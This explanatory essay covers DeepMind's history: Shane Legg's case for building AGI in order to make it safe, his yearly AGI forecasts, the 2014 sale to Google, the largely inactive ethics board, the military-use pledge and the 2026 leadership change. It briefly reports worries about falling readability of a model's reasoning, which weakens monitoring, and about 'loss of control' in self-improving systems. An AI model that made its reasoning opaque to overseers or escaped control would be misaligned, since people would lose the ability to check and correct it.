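One reader of Legg's interview objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, and that researchers could study a whole family of possible designs, verify that the family was safe and only then explore within it. This criticism is fair, since Legg's argument shows that safety research needs knowledge of AGI, not that it needs a company racing to make one. In practice, understanding AGI is hard to separate from building it. Much of what researchers know about neural networks comes from building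 them and seeing what they do, and nobody in 2011 could have verified the safety of a family of designs that included today's language models.

In 2009, a commenter on Wood's post accepted Legg's premise that people can make Friendly AI only after they understand AGI, but wrote that this was "possibly too late".

Later experience gives both sides some support. Researchers could hardly have developed the safety method of reading a model's reasoning before models reasoned in words, which is Legg's point. But Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in the readability of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). They warned that competition may weaken companies' motive to improve readability.

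The other problem with Legg's approach is that it adds to that race. Every team that a worried investor funds is one more team trying to build AGI, and its rivals can learn from its successes and be encouraged by them. Legg feared an arms race once large companies noticed AGI, and few things would make them notice sooner than visible progress by a small company.

A company too small to affect when AGI arrives will probably also have little effect on how safe it is. This weakens one reply Legg could make, that many groups would be working on AGI anyway and one more would make little difference. To have much influence on safety, a company has to be among the leaders, and it gets there by advancing the technology. So building AGI to make it safe is a good idea only if the company would use a lead to be more careful and its rivals are far enough behind for it to do so.

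### The forecasts

How much time there was for safety work depended on when AGI would arrive, and Legg published a forecast on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from December 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but the mean of his forecast was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

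Legg no longer thought computing power would be the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach $10^{18}$ calculations per second by 2020, and it did so about two years later than that. The remaining question was the algorithms. He thought the brain looked like a sensible AGI design with reinforcement learning at its core, but that neuroscientists wouldn't understand the cortex, the brain's outer layer, soon enough to help. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

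Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, challenged the 90 per cent. He wrote that other people with similar ability and knowledge didn't agree on those dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and trends in computing, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with AGI.

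Shulman had the better argument. People who study AGI design and the singularity mostly do so because they already think AGI may be near, so their agreement is weak evidence. Legg's reply does show that he wasn't hoping his forecast would come true.

In the June 2011 interview he gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which leaves a long tail of late dates. Counting in years from 2011, the mode is 14 and the mean is 17. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the bell curve, then

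$$e^{\mu-\sigma^2} = 14, \qquad e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} = 17$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $e^{3\sigma^2/2} = 17/14$, so $\sigma \approx 0.36$ and $\mu \approx 2.77$. The halfway point is $e^{\mu} \approx 16$ years, or 2027. The 10 and 90 per cent points are $e^{\mu \pm 1.28\sigma}$, about 10 and 25 years, or 2021 and 2036.

| Forecast | Early date | Middle | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
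| December 2009 | 2018 (start of 90% range) | 2028 (mean) | 2036 (end of 90% range) |
| June 2011 | 2018 (10%) | 2028 (50%) | 2050 (90%) |
| December 2011, as worked out above | 2021 (10%) | 2027 (50%) | 2036 (90%) |

Legg's two 2011 forecasts have similar midpoints, but the June forecast was much less certain. In June he gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050. The December curve puts those chances at about 1 per cent and more than 99 per cent, with the same mode and mean as in 2009. He may simply have picked round numbers for the June interview. 2028 is probably the safest figure to take as his real forecast, without reading much into the ranges.

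He also predicted in December 2011 that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things, but no single system combined them. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, one network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It came more than two years after his deadline and couldn't process sound.

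### Legg's position in 2026

Legg has kept 2028 as his forecast date for AGI. In December 2025 he gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by that year, meaning roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can. He repeated the forecast to the Financial Times in September 2026.

Keeping the same date for so long takes more confidence than it might seem. On the December 2011 curve, AGI had about a 43 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, the curve gives it only about a one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2028. So either Legg now thinks AGI is closer than his old curve implies, or minimal AGI is an easier target than the human-level AGI he had in mind in 2011. Recent progress would justify thinking AGI is closer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with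 the previous 18 months of results and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected less progress than occurred.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, told the Financial Times that the declaration was premature. As 凤凰网 reports, he found the models impressive but didn't think they met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

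The interview coincided with the launch of the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. The institute publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society, and Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. In their opening essay, the directors wrote that society needs "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" to reach a consensus (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). In 2011 Legg had complained that hardly anyone took the subject seriously. The essays don't represent Google's official view or commit the company to anything.

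According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the directors' current concerns include cyberattacks and biological risks, and they also mention possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems". Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety measures. Dario Amodei, head of the rival AI company Anthropic, had just proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without pausing development altogether. Legg called the idea "worth considering", but said people still needed to think carefully about how to do it.

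## Why did DeepMind sell to Google, and what became of the ethics board?

Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. The founders sold mainly because Google could supply money and computing power that their investors couldn't provide without another round of fundraising every year or two. In return, they reportedly secured an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. The board seems to have met once, in August 2015, and there is no public evidence that it ever changed a decision at Google.

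### Money and computers

Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, according to *Book Review*, but he disliked raising money and DeepMind needed more of it each year. Researchers were getting expensive. Google had bought Hinton's small company in March 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun that December to run a new AI laboratory, so DeepMind was competing for staff with two of the richest companies in the world.

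Hassabis seems to have chosen Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. The Atari program hadn't needed much, but DeepMind's later programs did. AlphaGo, its Go program, used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips when it beat the European champion in October 2015.

Hodson's sources, however, told him that DeepMind still had cash when it sold, and that it planned to pay for research by making games. The cash is easy to believe, as DeepMind had raised money only the year before. An unnamed source told the news site Re/code that the company had at least 50 staff and had secured more than $50 million, as quoted in TheDomains' *Google Acquires Artificial Intelligence Firm Deep Mind* (2014). Huxiu's figures imply only about $37 million.

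But a research company spends its cash quickly. Suppose each of 50 employees cost $250,000 a year, a made-up but reasonable figure. The payroll would be $12.5 million, and the $25 million round of 2013 would last two years, or less if the team grew or bought a lot of computers. Games were unlikely to earn enough in time. Hassabis had already spent seven years running a games studio that closed, and a second attempt would have taken up the researchers' time long before it earned anything. DeepMind could probably have stayed independent for another year or two, but Hassabis would have had to go back to investors almost immediately.

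*Book Review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. But OpenAI needed $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and investors in 2014 saw much less reason to invest that much.

### Facebook and Musk

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the acquisition himself, according to a Re/code report cited in Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014). Musk had bragged to Page about his investment in DeepMind, which may have unintentionally prompted the acquisition.

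Accounts differ on whether Facebook or Google made the better offer for DeepMind. Mallaby reports that Facebook offered more money. Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. But analysts told the Financial Times in February 2014 that Google had offered better terms, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014).

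Both accounts could be true if "terms" included computing power and the ethics board as well as the price. Mallaby's version is probably more accurate, because Hassabis took part in the talks and the analysts presumably didn't. But Hassabis also comes off well in it, as a scientist who turned down money for the sake of the mission. One of Facebook's later purchases does fit his description of Zuckerberg, though. Two months after the DeepMind sale, Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets.

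Musk tried to stop the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him, he and Nosek, the Founders Fund partner, tried to raise money for their own bid. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in a closet on a video call with Hassabis, and Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI.

*Book Review* criticizes Mallaby for saying little about why DeepMind rejected Musk, and says that other sources disagree about which offer promised more autonomy. DeepMind most likely rejected him because of money. Thiel had lost interest in funding DeepMind, and it was doubtful that Musk could raise enough without him, whereas Google clearly could.

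Musk's objection to Page was partly about values. While arguing with Musk at a party, Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Isaacson places the argument in 2013, which would make it a motive for trying to block the sale. Metz and colleagues place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. Musk could have known Page's views earlier, but the argument is weak evidence for his motives in January 2014.

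### The price

Google did not disclose the price when it confirmed the deal, and reports range from $400 million to about $660 million. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) converts $500 million to £302 million, or about $1.66 to the pound, and the table applies that rate to the other reports. These include £400 million, from both The Times Magazine and The Guardian, and $650 million, from an account of Mallaby's book.

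The last column tests Hodson's claim that early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent. A gain of that size would turn the £1.4 million from Thiel and Founders Fund into about £71 million, or 51 times the original investment. The column shows what share of DeepMind they would have needed to hold at the sale to receive that much.

| Source | Reported price | In pounds | Share needed for a 5,000% return |
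|---|---|---|---|
| Re/code, 2014 | $400 million | £242 million | 30% |
| The Information, 2014 | over $500 million | over £302 million | under 24% |
| Hodson, 2019 | $600 million | £362 million | 20% |
| Account of Mallaby's book, 2026 | $650 million | £393 million | 18% |
| The Times Magazine and The Guardian | £400 million (about $660 million) | £400 million | 18% |

For the 5,000 per cent figure to be right at Hodson's own price, the early investors would have needed about a fifth of the company. If they began with nearly half, as Huxiu reports, their share must have shrunk by more than half as DeepMind issued new shares. Two later rounds that each sold about 35 per cent of the company would have diluted them that much. That is a lot for one round, but shares for staff would account for some of the dilution. The figure is therefore plausible as a round number.

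The higher prices are probably more accurate. The two lowest leaked in the first day or so, while the later figures of $600 million, $650 million and £400 million are close to one another. The later figures may not be independent, though, since journalists often copy prices from earlier articles. A writer could also have turned Re/code's $400 million into £400 million by mistake.

### What Google promised

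The Information reported on the ethics board on 26 January 2014, citing two unnamed people. Other articles that day repeated the news, but not all of them specified whether the board could stop Google from doing something or only object. A story quoted on the blog Afflictor said the board had authority to determine how Google could use AI research, and that DeepMind had insisted on this before agreeing to sell. TheDomains reported only that Google was setting up a board to make sure nobody abused the technology.

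Hassabis confirmed a year later, in a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, that the board was part of the acquisition agreement. He described it as an independent advisory committee that was still being formed. Because he had negotiated the deal, his account is good evidence that Google promised a board. The word "advisory" suggests that the board would have no binding power.

In January 2017, three years after the sale, The Guardian asked what had become of the ethics board. Neither company would say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had met. There can be good reasons to keep a board's discussions private, but keeping its members' names secret is harder to justify, because outsiders can't judge whether a board is independent without knowing who is on it.

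Hodson reported in 2019 that, according to an unnamed source, DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition. The agreement reportedly gives the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind builds, no matter when. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement, but it told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority from its early days.

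The only evidence that the contract existed is one person's account, and nobody has published the text. But Google could plausibly have signed it. In 2014 most researchers thought AGI was very far off, if it was possible at all, so Google gave up almost nothing at the time by making a promise about who would control it. Some of Hodson's other sources still doubted in 2019 that DeepMind would ever build AGI, according to Futurism's summary of the article.

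Even if the contract is as Hodson's source described it, it has two weaknesses. Futurism describes the board as controlled by Hassabis and his original team rather than by Google, which would protect DeepMind from Google but leave the founders overseeing themselves. The board's control also begins only once DeepMind has built AGI, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. In 2026, Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, while Legg said it was too early. Google would have a strong reason to side with Legg if acknowledging that DeepMind had built AGI meant handing control of it to the board.

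### The meeting at SpaceX

According to Mallaby's book, DeepMind's safety board first met at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. The meeting produced no agreement.

Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. This helps explain why Musk was invited to join the board even though he had tried to block the sale and was still bitter about it. A rival who joined would have less reason to start a project of his own. Hassabis's plan resembles the single coordinated project that Legg had criticised in 2009.

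The ethics board failed within months. In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans against him. They could answer that hearing the plans made them want an alternative to Google. The meeting may have hastened the arms race that Legg feared.

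This may have been the board Google had promised. The timing fits, since Hassabis had said in January that the committee was still being formed. Metz and colleagues call it the ethics board and report that it never met again. But a board with legal control over AGI is unlikely to have included Musk, who wanted to build AGI himself, and Hodson's sources were still describing a board of founders four years later.

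There may have been two bodies, an advisory panel with outside members that met once and a board of founders that existed mainly in a contract. That would reconcile most of the accounts. The SpaceX gathering was probably the first meeting of the board that The Information reported on in 2014.

According to *Book Review*, Suleyman had pressed Google for an ethics board harder than the other founders had, but lacked the political skills to make it work. That seems a little harsh, because after the sale the founders' main remaining threat was to leave, and a more skilful politician would have had the same problem.

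### Project Mario

The founders spent several years trying to win independence from Google, an effort Mallaby calls Project Mario. Metz and colleagues report that they tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google gave them and their staff higher pay and more shares. Talks about a looser arrangement continued. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because its leaders thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, nearly the reverse of what the founders had asked for in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

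### Military use

Another reported condition of the sale was a ban on military use. The evidence for this one is better, because Hassabis himself told Levy in the same 2015 interview that no DeepMind technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes. He said this was a term of the acquisition rather than a matter for the committee.

Google made a separate and more public promise in 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Its new AI principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that language in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

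The change in principles did not by itself cancel a term of the 2014 sale, but Google's later conduct is hard to reconcile with that term. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which Google DeepMind develops, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google might argue that the old term covered only the London company's own technology, or that it lapsed with the merger, and nobody outside can check without the contract. But if the term still means what Hassabis said it meant in 2015, Google appears to be breaking it.

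More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June over the deal after months of arguing against it internally. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May some of the London staff began a bid to unionise, which Nolan traces to the change of principles in 2025. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

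Google had commercial reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. That makes Google's decision easier to understand, but a ban on military use is only worth having if a company keeps to it even when breaking it would be profitable.

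### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced new leadership for Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became the lab's chairman and also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of the Atari paper, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, not as chief executive.

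According to Google, Hassabis chose to step back to concentrate on science and long-term strategy. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he told staff he believed AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Semafor report that he had been handing over Gemini and other consumer work for about a year. Google's account fits what people had long known about him, since he hated fundraising in 2013 and running a product business in a race with OpenAI is unlikely to have suited him much better.

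Many insiders saw a transfer of power instead. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a press report, based on a dozen people familiar with the company, that executives had become frustrated with Hassabis and that Google was moving control of AI from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved there the year before and had a desk beside Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several leading researchers had left for rivals. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that losing the chief executive's post meant losing some of the laboratory's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google did not attribute the change to the delays, although Pichai's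 memo called for faster work.

The two readings are compatible, since Hassabis could have been glad to give up work that his superiors were glad to take from him. The year-long handover fits that explanation better than a sudden dismissal. Whatever the motive, the founders now have less control. Suleyman left Google in 2022, Legg doesn't run the laboratory, and Hassabis no longer directs Gemini. If the founders still have a contractual right to control AGI, they would have to enforce it against a company that runs the project without them.
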